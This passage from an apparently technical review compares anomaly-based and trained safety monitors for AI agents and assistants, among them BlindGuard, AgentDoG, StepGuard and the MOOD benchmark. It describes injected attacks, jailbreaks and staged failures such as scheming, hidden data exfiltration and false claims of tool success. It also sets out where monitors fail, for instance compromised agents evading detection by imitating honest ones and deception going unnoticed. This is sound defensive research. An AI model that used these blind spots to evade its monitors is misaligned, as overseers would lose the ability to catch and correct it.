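Miao and colleagues simulated groups of GPT-4o mini agents connected as a chain, a tree, a star or a random network. They compared BlindGuard with G-Safeguard, a detector trained on labelled examples of compromised agents. The table shows their results averaged over the four layouts. "Attack success" is the attack's success rate after three rounds of discussion.

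| Attack | AUROC, BlindGuard | AUROC, G-Safeguard | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, BlindGuard | Attack success, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompt, common-sense questions | 78.9% | 99.7% | 41.9% | 24.9% | 19.1% |
| Malicious prompt, exam questions | 85.2% | 98.9% | 37.6% | 21.8% | 18.5% |
| Malicious prompt, maths problems | 68.7% | 98.7% | 11.9% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
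| Misuse of tools | 86.3% | 99.6% | 44.1% | 14.8% | 6.8% |
| False memories, PoisonRAG | 82.7% | 99.7% | 22.8% | 8.4% | 3.9% |
| False memories, common-sense questions | 74.7% | 95.1% | 24.8% | 8.2% | 5.3% |

BlindGuard reduced every kind of attack, but G-Safeguard was far better at identifying the compromised agents when it had trained on labelled attacks. However, when G-Safeguard trained on malicious prompts and was tested on false memories, using the common-sense questions, its average AUROC was only 61.1%, compared with 76.4% for BlindGuard. This direct test shows how badly a detector trained on known attacks can do on a new kind of fault, though it covers only one pair of attacks on one set of questions.

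The synthetic anomalies are not the main source of BlindGuard's advantage over G-Safeguard. Most of its success against false memories seems to come from comparing each agent with its group, which requires no anomalies. When Miao and colleagues computed the suspicion score directly from the original embeddings, with no noise and no training, it had an average AUROC of 72.6% on this attack, about two points below BlindGuard's 74.7%. The noise helped more against malicious prompts, where training raised the average from 69.8% to 78.9%, although the untrained score was better in the random network.

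Each simulation had exactly three compromised agents, and BlindGuard always flagged the three most suspicious. A real developer wouldn't know how many agents were compromised. With a fixed threshold instead, BlindGuard did almost as well against malicious prompts and a little worse against false memories.

The score also relies on honest agents being the majority. In July 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose a detector of this kind had found a similarity of 0.9 among the attackers, 0.9 among the other agents, and 0.3 between attackers and non-attackers. The attackers' average similarity to the whole group would be 0.65 and the other agents' would be 0.55, so the detector would rate the agents that stayed out of the attack as more suspicious.

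Malicious agents can evade detection by sounding like the others. In one discussion that Miao and colleagues examined, a compromised agent could stay on topic and add plausible doubts unnoticed. An honest agent risked being flagged for laying out its calculation in an unusual way. Deliberate imitation was less successful, as BlindGuard's AUROC stayed between 76% and 84% when the researchers told compromised agents to copy the reasoning behind the correct answer.

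### Injecting risks from a list

Random noise gives a developer nothing to read or correct. Other researchers list possible risks and have language models write agent runs that contain them. Huang and colleagues (2025) built an early example, AuraGen, along with a guard model called Safiron. According to *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), AuraGen writes harmless plans and injects different types of risk into them. Safiron checks an agent's complete plan before the agent acts. The labels apply to whole plans, and the examples contain no tool results, so they can't show how an agent reacts to something it finds while acting.

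*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a pipeline that generates complete runs. For each run, the pipeline draws one item from each of three lists: 8 sources of risk, such as instructions hidden in a web page; 14 ways to fail, such as acting without confirmation; and 10 kinds of harm, such as financial loss. This allows 1,120 combinations. The pipeline also selects some of about 10,000 tools. A planning model then designs a task and chooses the point where the risk appears, and other models write the user's request, the agent's actions and the tools' responses.

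The plan also specifies whether the agent notices the danger. In a safe run, the agent recognises a malicious instruction and avoids it, while in an unsafe run it carries on. Both kinds of run contain an attack, so a detector can't do well by flagging every attack. Automatic checks removed about 48% of the runs, for example because the agent's behaviour didn't match the intended risk.

The laboratory fine-tuned small models on this data and tested them on two benchmarks from other teams. Training raised the accuracy of the version based on Qwen3-4B from 68.4% to 91.8% on R-Judge and from 60.9% to 80.4% on ASSE-Safety. GPT-5.2, a much stronger general model from OpenAI, scored 90.8% and 77.4% with only a prompt. These are good results, but judging from the reported figures, the trained detector flagged about 15% of safe runs on each benchmark.

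### What happened when the benchmark changed

The laboratory also tested AgentDoG on ATBench, which came from the same pipeline but used tools absent from training. On the first version, with 500 runs, the detector was 92.8% accurate. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) reports that the same detector was only 64.0% accurate on a later version with 1,000 runs. The detector's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 10% of safe runs in the first version and about 61% in the later one.

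GPT-5.2's score also fell, from 90.0% to 69.0%, so the new version seems harder for any detector. Even so, a developer who relied on the original test would have expected one false alarm in every ten safe runs. Testing with unfamiliar tools was not enough to reveal the problem.

For AgentDoG 1.5, the laboratory trained on only about 1,000 examples, selected from a larger pool. It first prepared a small set of target cases, each with a right and a wrong verdict. For each case, it computed the gradient of the loss on the right verdict minus the gradient on the wrong one, and it combined these differences into a weighted average g. If g_z is the gradient of the loss on a training example z, the example's score is

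s(z) = g_z · g.

A training step on z moves the model's parameters in the direction −g_z, so a high score means the step should make right verdicts more likely relative to wrong ones. The laboratory kept the examples with the highest scores. This removes data that don't help with the target cases, but somebody has to choose those cases, so the method favours faults the developer already has in mind.

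The new 4-billion-parameter detector had the same F1 on R-Judge as the original, 92.7%, and was 72.4% accurate on the new ATBench, where GPT-5.4 scored 73.7%. The new detector still flagged about 35% of safe runs. It started from a newer and stronger base model than the original, so the comparison doesn't show how much the selection of examples contributed.

Injecting a known risk also lets a developer train a detector to explain what went wrong. AgentDoG 1.5 correctly identified the source of risk in 75.2% of unsafe runs in the new ATBench, but the failure mode in only 27.5%. A reviewer given the wrong explanation could look in the wrong part of a long transcript.

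### Several endings for the same run

Two runs can still differ in ways that have nothing to do with safety. If unsafe runs more often involve payments, for example, a detector may learn to distrust payments. Zheng and colleagues reduce this problem by giving one run several endings. Suppose the shop's agent opens a customer's message and finds a hidden instruction to refund £200 to another account. The training data would contain these four runs:

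| Run | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Unsafe | It sends the £200 |
| Refusal | It declines to send the money |
| Safe alternative | It ignores the instruction and answers the customer's question |
| Harmless use of the same tools | In a separate conversation, it issues a refund that a customer is owed |

The first three runs are identical up to the decision. A detector that reads only the shared part must give them the same score, so it can't use the subject, the available tools or the presence of an attack to tell them apart. Models write all three endings, so the detector can't spot the unsafe one by a change of writer, as it might in TrajBench. The fourth run teaches the detector that a refund isn't unsafe in itself. Some clues may remain after the decision, such as stock refusal phrases, but the run with a safe alternative makes them less useful.

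Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, StepGuard, on 3,000 of these examples. StepGuard can judge a finished run or check an action before the agent takes it. After training, it recognised 91.1% of unsafe cases but only 69.3% of safe ones. The researchers then continued training with more weight on whichever class the model was judging less accurately. Accuracy fell to 86.4% on unsafe cases and rose to 78.4% on safe ones, so StepGuard still flagged more than a fifth of safe cases.

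In one comparison, adding the harmless runs with the same tools raised F1 from 69.2% to 75.2% on a test of harmful actions. Labels on unfinished runs raised average accuracy on three tests of complete runs from 80.4% to 83.8%. Neither result measures the benefit of the shared beginning separately.

Zheng and colleagues also tested StepGuard on new sources of risk. They trained it on two sources, openly malicious requests and instructions hidden in outside content, then tested it on the other six in ATBench. Its accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 76.8% when trained on all eight sources and 49.6% for the untrained model.

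This comes closer to testing on an unforeseen fault than TrajAD's test on a new domain does, but it leaves only the origin of the danger out of training. The agent can still fail in the same way, such as by sending private data to an outsider, whether the instruction to do so was in a web page or a tool's description. Zheng and colleagues also took their risk types and tools from ATBench's approach, so the training and test runs had a lot in common. A stricter test would leave a whole type of failure out of training, such as sending private data to outsiders.

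### Results on tests from other pipelines

The next table leaves out ATBench and shows accuracy on four benchmarks that come from other pipelines. R-Judge and ASSE-Security contain complete runs, while the two TS-Bench tests cover single actions. StepGuard and this version of AgentDoG started from the Qwen3-4B model in the third row. Llama Guard 3 is a guard model for ordinary conversations.

| Detector | R-Judge | ASSE-Security | TS-Bench-Dojo | TS-Bench-Harm |
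|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 89.2% | 88.6% | 95.7% | 73.8% |
| AgentDoG | 88.7% | 71.7% | 53.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, not trained for this | 70.0% | 84.6% | 86.6% | 72.1% |
| Safiron | 53.5% | 52.6% | 76.8% | 53.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 48.4% | 43.3% | 73.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 91.8% | 91.3% | 93.9% | 68.8% |

StepGuard improved on its starting model on all four tests, so what it learned from injected risks carries over to other data. The gains ranged from 1.7 points on TS-Bench-Harm to 19.2 on R-Judge. StepGuard performed about as well as GPT-5.4, and a model of its size is much cheaper to run on every action.

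AgentDoG had a similar gain on R-Judge but did worse than its starting model on the other three tests. Training on injected risks had made it flag too many safe cases. In a further comparison by Zheng and colleagues, AgentDoG caught 98.8% of unsafe cases but accepted only 26.5% of safe ones. It was trained on complete runs, which may explain its poor results on single actions but not its poor result on ASSE-Security, which also uses complete runs. Safiron was trained to judge plans, so none of these tests suits it well.

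Llama Guard 3 did best on TS-Bench-Harm, although it isn't designed for agents. The harm in that benchmark may often be visible in the text of the request, where an ordinary guard model can recognise it.

Zheng and colleagues also let StepGuard block actions while an agent worked. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, where attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads, StepGuard cut the average success rate of attacks by 77.3%, while the agent's performance on its normal tasks fell by only 2.8 points. On AgentHarm, which includes openly harmful requests, the score for harmful behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks also fell by about a quarter, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

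### Staged runs and real incidents

All these results are weak evidence about real incidents because they come from staged runs, in which researchers or their models set up the danger in advance. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested BlindGuard only in simulations. Zheng and colleagues note that their tests don't fully cover longer tasks, groups of agents or attackers who adapt to the guard. Trajectory Guard's test on existing logs of failed runs couldn't measure false alarms.

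Real runs can also be much longer than the staged ones. A run in the new ATBench has about nine turns on average, while a capable agent may take hundreds of actions on a single task. If a monitor checks every action with a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, it would raise a false alarm in about 9% of harmless runs with nine actions, but in about 87% of those with 200. To raise false alarms in only 1% of the 200-action runs, the developer would have to reduce the false positive rate to about 1 in 20,000 actions.

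## Whether an unusual output is a good sign of an unsafe one

A detector of unusual outputs can catch a failure that no policy mentions, but it can also flag harmless outputs that are unusual and miss harmful ones that look ordinary, as the table in the first section showed. When harm is rare, the value of a flag depends mostly on the false positive rate, which new users or tools can raise sharply. If the detector flags a larger share of safe outputs than of unsafe ones, a flag lowers the probability that an output is unsafe.

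MOOD, the benchmark by Feng and colleagues, measures both recall and false alarms on conversations with an assistant.

### How MOOD keeps failures out of training

Existing guard models were trained on vast safety datasets, so outside researchers can't easily find a failure that those datasets don't cover. If they did find one, developers would soon train the next models on it. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on a restricted set of data.

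The guard models' training set has 85,164 conversations. The researchers took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection from Anthropic, and had a language model answer them with a chosen level of harmful intent. Another model rated how harmful each answer actually was, and the researchers used these scores to sort the conversations into safe and unsafe. The seven test sets contain other kinds of failures.

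| Failure | What the assistant does | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request that the user has disguised to get past its safeguards | 583 |
| Missing tools | Pretends that a failed or nonexistent tool worked | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool use | Secretly uses a tool, for example to send a user's data to an outsider | 1,488 |
| Insecure code | Writes code with a security flaw | 1,998 |
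| Scheming | Plans harm in its written reasoning and tries to avoid detection | 1,006 |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 2,203 |
| Controlling | Steers the user towards behaviour that will hurt them | 1,499 |

The first four sets have prompts that differ from the training data, while the last three have familiar prompts and new answers. The pre-training data for the underlying language models probably included descriptions of many of these failures, but Feng and colleagues argue that a guard model learns what counts as unsafe mainly from later training.

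Feng and colleagues also had a language model search samples of the guard models' training data for each failure. It flagged most failures in about 1% of conversations or fewer, but jailbreaks in 2.9% and controlling behaviour in 7.8%. They attribute most of these matches to the language model's mistakes. If some are genuine, the test of controlling behaviour, on which their monitors do best, is easier than it should be.

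Many of the failures are staged. In the paper's scheming example, the assistant states its harmful aim in its reasoning, which a real system might not do.

### Adding an OOD score to a guard score

Feng and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 2,160 safe conversations of the familiar kind, then measure recall on each type of failure. The threshold depends on only about 22 conversations, so small differences in recall may be due to chance.

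For perplexity, they fine-tune a language model on the safe training conversations. For Mahalanobis distance, they fit a Gaussian to the guard model's own activations on those conversations, taken at the last token. They combine either score with the guard model's score by adding them:

S_combined(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x).

The weight λ is necessary because Mahalanobis distances are typically between 50 and 100, while guard scores are much smaller. The researchers choose the largest λ that doesn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% false positive rate, so they never tune it on the failures they held out. They combine the two OOD detectors by putting their scores on a common scale and averaging them.

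Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 5. An ordinary conversation with a guard score of −4 and a distance of 60 gets −4 + 6 = 2 and passes. An unfamiliar failure with a guard score of −2 and a distance of 100 gets −2 + 10 = 8, so the monitor flags it. But if the guard model had been more confident that this failure was safe and scored it −9, the total would be 1 and it would pass. Adding the scores can therefore miss outputs that one of the detectors would flag alone.

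### What the combination caught

The table gives recall for monitors built from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters.

| Failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
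| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven new kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report that OOD detection raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. Those figures match the average of all eight rows, including the one for familiar unsafe conversations. On the seven new kinds alone, the guard model caught 31.3%, so the 38.8% given earlier for unforeseen failures is too high. OOD detection improves recall slightly more on this measure, by about 8 points.

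Nearly all of that gain comes from jailbreaks, scheming, sycophancy and controlling behaviour. On insecure code and both kinds of tool deception, no method Feng and colleagues tried caught as many as 20% of cases. A language model prompted to score conversations against written principles came closest, catching 14.7% of hidden tool use. It did badly overall because it gave very poor scores to some safe conversations, so the researchers had to set a very strict threshold. Taking the highest score from five guard models didn't help, since all five tended to make the same mistakes.

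The benefit also depends on how many false alarms the developer will accept. Adding both detectors raised the eight-set average from 44.1% to 50.2% at a 2% false positive rate, but only from 33.7% to 35.5% at 0.5%. The exact numbers are uncertain, because the same set of results gives 44.8% for the full combination at 1%, slightly below the main figure. But the small gain at 0.5% is discouraging for a monitor of rare harms, which may need a far lower false positive rate.

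### Why deception and insecure code get through

Feng and colleagues examined the perplexity of individual tokens to see why the score works on some failures and not on others. Sycophantic answers contain many surprising tokens because the flattery runs throughout. A conversation with tool deception contains very few, and averaging over all the tokens hides them.

In the to-do list example from the first section, every sentence the assistant writes is ordinary, and the failure is that its report does not match the tool's error message.

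For the Mahalanobis detector, the researchers plotted the activations of a guard model built from Qwen2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Familiar conversations fell mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Sycophantic and controlling answers fell along the same line, so their activations were already fairly familiar and the extra detector added little. Tool deception and insecure code lay further from the line, and the detector gave the largest relative improvements on them.

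But those relative improvements start from almost nothing. Recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, while recall on jailbreaks rose by 22 points. A point far from the line in a plot may not have a high combined score, because the plot shows only a few of the many directions in which activations vary. A guard model's confident rating of a conversation as safe can also offset a large distance.

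Activations can also lose the relevant information. Feng and colleagues point out that a model may represent two conversations almost identically if its training never required it to tell them apart. For example, a guard model that was never trained to check code for security flaws may not represent those flaws.

The eight-set average fell from 44.8% to 39.4% when the detector used last-token activations from the original language model, before guard training, instead of the guard model's activations. The better-scoring version fits its Gaussian only to safe conversations, but its activations come from a model trained on labelled unsafe ones. This weakens MOOD as evidence for detectors that learn only from normal data.

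### A small combination against a large guard model

Feng and colleagues say that adding OOD detection to a small guard model helps more than using a guard model 20 times larger. With Qwen2.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model combined with both OOD detectors averaged 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. The combination needs a second small model to compute perplexity, but it would still take much less compute to run than the larger guard model.

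The 0.7-point lead depends on scheming conversations, of which the small combination caught 43.3% and the large guard model only 24.8%. But the small guard model caught 35.8% without any OOD detection, so OOD detection doesn't explain most of this difference. On the other six new kinds of failure, the large guard model did slightly better, averaging 29.1% against 27.6%. It also caught more of the familiar harms, 88.6% against 84.2%.

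Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models did better both with and without OOD detection. For Gemma 2, going from 9 to 27 billion parameters raised the guard model's average from 38.8% to 40.4% but lowered the full combination's average from 45.7% to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect that the 27-billion-parameter model needed different training settings.

The rule for choosing λ may also have contributed. At 27 billion parameters, the full combination's results are almost the same as the guard model's alone, which suggests that the rule gave the OOD score very little weight. The rule allows no loss of recall on the 784 familiar unsafe conversations, so one or two borderline conversations could have kept λ small. A developer might do better by accepting slightly lower recall on familiar harms to give the OOD score more weight.

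### What happened with harmless Swahili

To measure false alarms, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. They kept the thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Monitor | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| With both | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

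The combination with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of these harmless conversations but only 1.8% of the conversations with insecure code. It detects unfamiliarity well, but a change of language moves the activations much further than a security flaw does, so in this comparison the safe outputs are more unusual than the unsafe ones.

If even 1% of safe conversations were in an unfamiliar language, this monitor's overall false positive rate would roughly double, from 1% to about 2%. Perplexity looks like a better tradeoff, because it provided well over half of the full combination's gain on the seven new failures and flagged about a ninth as many Swahili conversations.

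### Adding harmless novelty to the normal data

Feng and colleagues reply that developers can check unusual conversations and add the harmless ones to the normal data. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's data reduced the false positive rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%.

So few examples can have such a large effect because the distance divides by the variance of the normal data. Suppose the n original examples have a variance of σ² in some direction, and the developer adds m examples that all lie d units from the mean in that direction. Once the developer recomputes the mean and variance, the squared distance of the new examples falls from d²/σ² to approximately

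d² / (σ² + (m/n)d²)

when m is much smaller than n. With n = 40,000, m = 20, σ = 1 and d = 90, the squared distance falls from 8,100 to about 1,600, so the distance falls from 90 to 40. Real Swahili conversations won't all lie at one point, but they probably share a large shift in the same direction.

By the same calculation, the larger variance also lowers the score of a harmful conversation that lies in that direction, so the detector could miss it. MOOD has no unsafe Swahili conversations, so the unchanged recall doesn't show whether the detector can still find harm in Swahili. The guard model's 0% false positive rate is similarly inconclusive, because a guard model that accepted everything in Swahili would get the same result.

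Swahili is also a convenient case because the new conversations share an obvious feature, and the researchers knew they were safe because they had translated safe ones. A developer whose users start sending legal contracts, medical scans and an unfamiliar programming language in the same week would have to review examples of each. Some changes make almost everything unfamiliar at once. When Solomon and colleagues gave their agents a weather tool, the detector flagged 89% of normal runs.

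The remedy is therefore practical when unusual outputs fall into a few large groups that a reviewer can recognise and check. It works less well when the outputs have little in common, since approving one does little to stop the detector from flagging the next. Reviewers can also mistakenly approve a subtle failure and add it to the normal data, which makes the detector less likely to flag similar failures.

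### Whether more varied training data would do instead

Commercial guard models are trained on many more kinds of failure than MOOD's training set contains. With enough variety, a guard model might learn to recognise unsafe behaviour in general and no longer need an OOD detector. To test this, Feng and colleagues moved some of MOOD's test sets into the training data.

Seven guard models were first trained, each with one extra type of failure. Some of these types resemble each other, which makes the results harder to interpret. For example, training on hidden tool use raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, but that may show only that the two forms of deception are similar.

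The researchers therefore measured detection of each type of failure in two ways. First, they trained six guard models, each on a different one of the other types, and counted a failure as caught if any of them flagged it. Second, they trained a single guard model on all six other types together. Both approaches benefit when another type resembles the one being tested, but only the second lets one model learn from all six. The table gives recall for Gemma 2 9B.

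| Failure left out | Original guard model | Any of six guard models | One guard model trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
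| Average | 31.3% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

Training a single guard model on all six types together helped a lot with scheming and hidden tool use, but made little difference or gave slightly worse results elsewhere. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone. The results for Qwen2.5 32B support this conclusion, since the single guard model caught only 7.3% of missing-tool failures, while the six separate ones together caught 27.8%.

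But the comparison probably understates the value of variety. Each of the six guard models has its own 1% false positive rate, so together they could flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations. The single model did about as well or better on most types while flagging only 1% of them.

More labelled data also helped more than OOD detection did. The single guard model averaged 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both OOD detectors. The comparison is uneven, because only the single model was trained on related failures, but it suggests that a developer with examples of several kinds of failure should train on them first. The experiment used guard models alone, so it doesn't show how much an OOD detector would add to the better-trained one. That model still missed about 98% of the insecure code, so there is clearly room for improvement.

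### Jailbreaks as anomalies

Before MOOD, most researchers who applied OOD detection to language model safety studied jailbreaks, usually with detectors that judge the user's request before the model answers. Jailbreaks often have an unusual form, so they suit this approach. In MOOD, OOD detection also helped more with jailbreaks than with any other failure.

*JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector of attacks on models that accept both images and text. GPT-4o turned a policy on harmful content into short concepts, such as "data breaches" for privacy. The detector measures how similar each request is to every concept, and an autoencoder trained on harmless requests reconstructs these similarities. A high reconstruction error suggests an attack. The detector needs no examples of attacks, but the policy still determines which differences it measures.

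JailDAM had an overall AUROC of 95.5% on three collections of attacks. But all the harmless requests in the test came from a single dataset, so a detector could do well by recognising that dataset and treating everything else as an attack. Nian and colleagues also give no false positive rate at a fixed threshold.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports that a plain Mahalanobis detector fitted to 414 harmless examples reached an AUROC of 99.4% on a test of the same design, so the test was easy. Adding harmless requests from unfamiliar sources, including questions about medical images, lowered JailDAM's AUROC from 91.3% to 70.6% and the share of its flags that were correct from 95% to 57%. Adding harmless examples tends to lower that share anyway, but it doesn't automatically lower the AUROC. On a broader test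 with equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, JailDAM caught 70.6% of the attacks and flagged 27.1% of the harmless requests.

The paper's remedy is to compare each request with known attacks as well as with harmless requests. One version takes the request's Mahalanobis distance from the nearest group of harmless requests and subtracts its distance from the nearest group of attacks. A harmless but unfamiliar request might be 90 units from the nearest harmless group and 95 from the nearest attack group, so it scores a low −5. An attack might also be 90 units from the nearest harmless group but only 40 from the nearest attack group, so it scores 50. A detector that used only the distance from harmless requests would give both the same score.

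In its best setting on one model, this version caught 97.2% of attacks, including a type absent from training, with a false positive rate of 15.2%. Both figures are better than JailDAM's, but 15.2% is still a lot of false alarms, partly because the researchers didn't choose the threshold to keep them rare. Because the detector relies on comparison with known attacks, it also failed on conversations that become harmful gradually over several turns until the researchers gave it examples. Five to ten examples improved it dramatically, but a developer wouldn't have any for an unforeseen failure.

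In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) combine classification with anomaly detection. At each selected layer of the monitored model, they train a simple classifier to tell harmless requests from openly harmful ones, with no jailbreaks in the training data. Each classifier outputs a probability, and an autoencoder learns to rebuild the list of these probabilities for harmless requests only. An unusual pattern across the layers therefore produces a large error.

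The average AUROC over six kinds of attack ranged from 97.0% to 98.4% across three models. Performance dropped sharply when Liang and colleagues gave the autoencoder the raw activations instead of the classifiers' outputs. They also report that harmless but unfamiliar requests got low scores. But their threshold lets through only 90% of held-out harmless requests, so the detector should flag about 10% of harmless requests even when they are of a familiar kind.

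This result fits MOOD, where Mahalanobis distance worked better on the guard model's activations than on the original model's. In both cases, training on labelled examples had already made the features reflect something about harm, so a large difference was more likely to concern safety and less likely to concern language or subject. Unusualness is a better sign of danger when the detector measures it in features like these. But a failure that the features don't represent, as may have happened with security flaws in MOOD, will still look normal.

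### Synthetic anomalies and MOOD

Feng and colleagues did not train any of their OOD detectors on real or synthetic outliers. No later work appears to have trained a detector on synthetic anomalies and tested it on MOOD, so there is no direct comparison of the two main approaches on that benchmark yet.

A language model wrote the unsafe conversations used to train the Gemma 2 9B guard model, so the guard model's results give some evidence about bad examples of this kind. It caught 90.8% of new conversations made in the same way, but an average of 31.3% across the other seven kinds of failure. Some of those kinds are much further from its training data than others, so the drop reflects what the generated examples left out as well as any shortcuts in how the language model wrote them.

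Perturbing existing conversations might help with the failures that every method missed. A developer could take a conversation in which a tool worked, replace the tool's result with an error message and leave the assistant's claim of success unchanged. This would reproduce MOOD's missing-tools failure almost exactly, but the developer would have to think of that failure first. Randomly swapping tool results between conversations would require less foresight. It could teach the detector to check whether a reply matches the result before it, but many mismatches would be so obvious that the detector could catch them without learning to notice a false claim of success.
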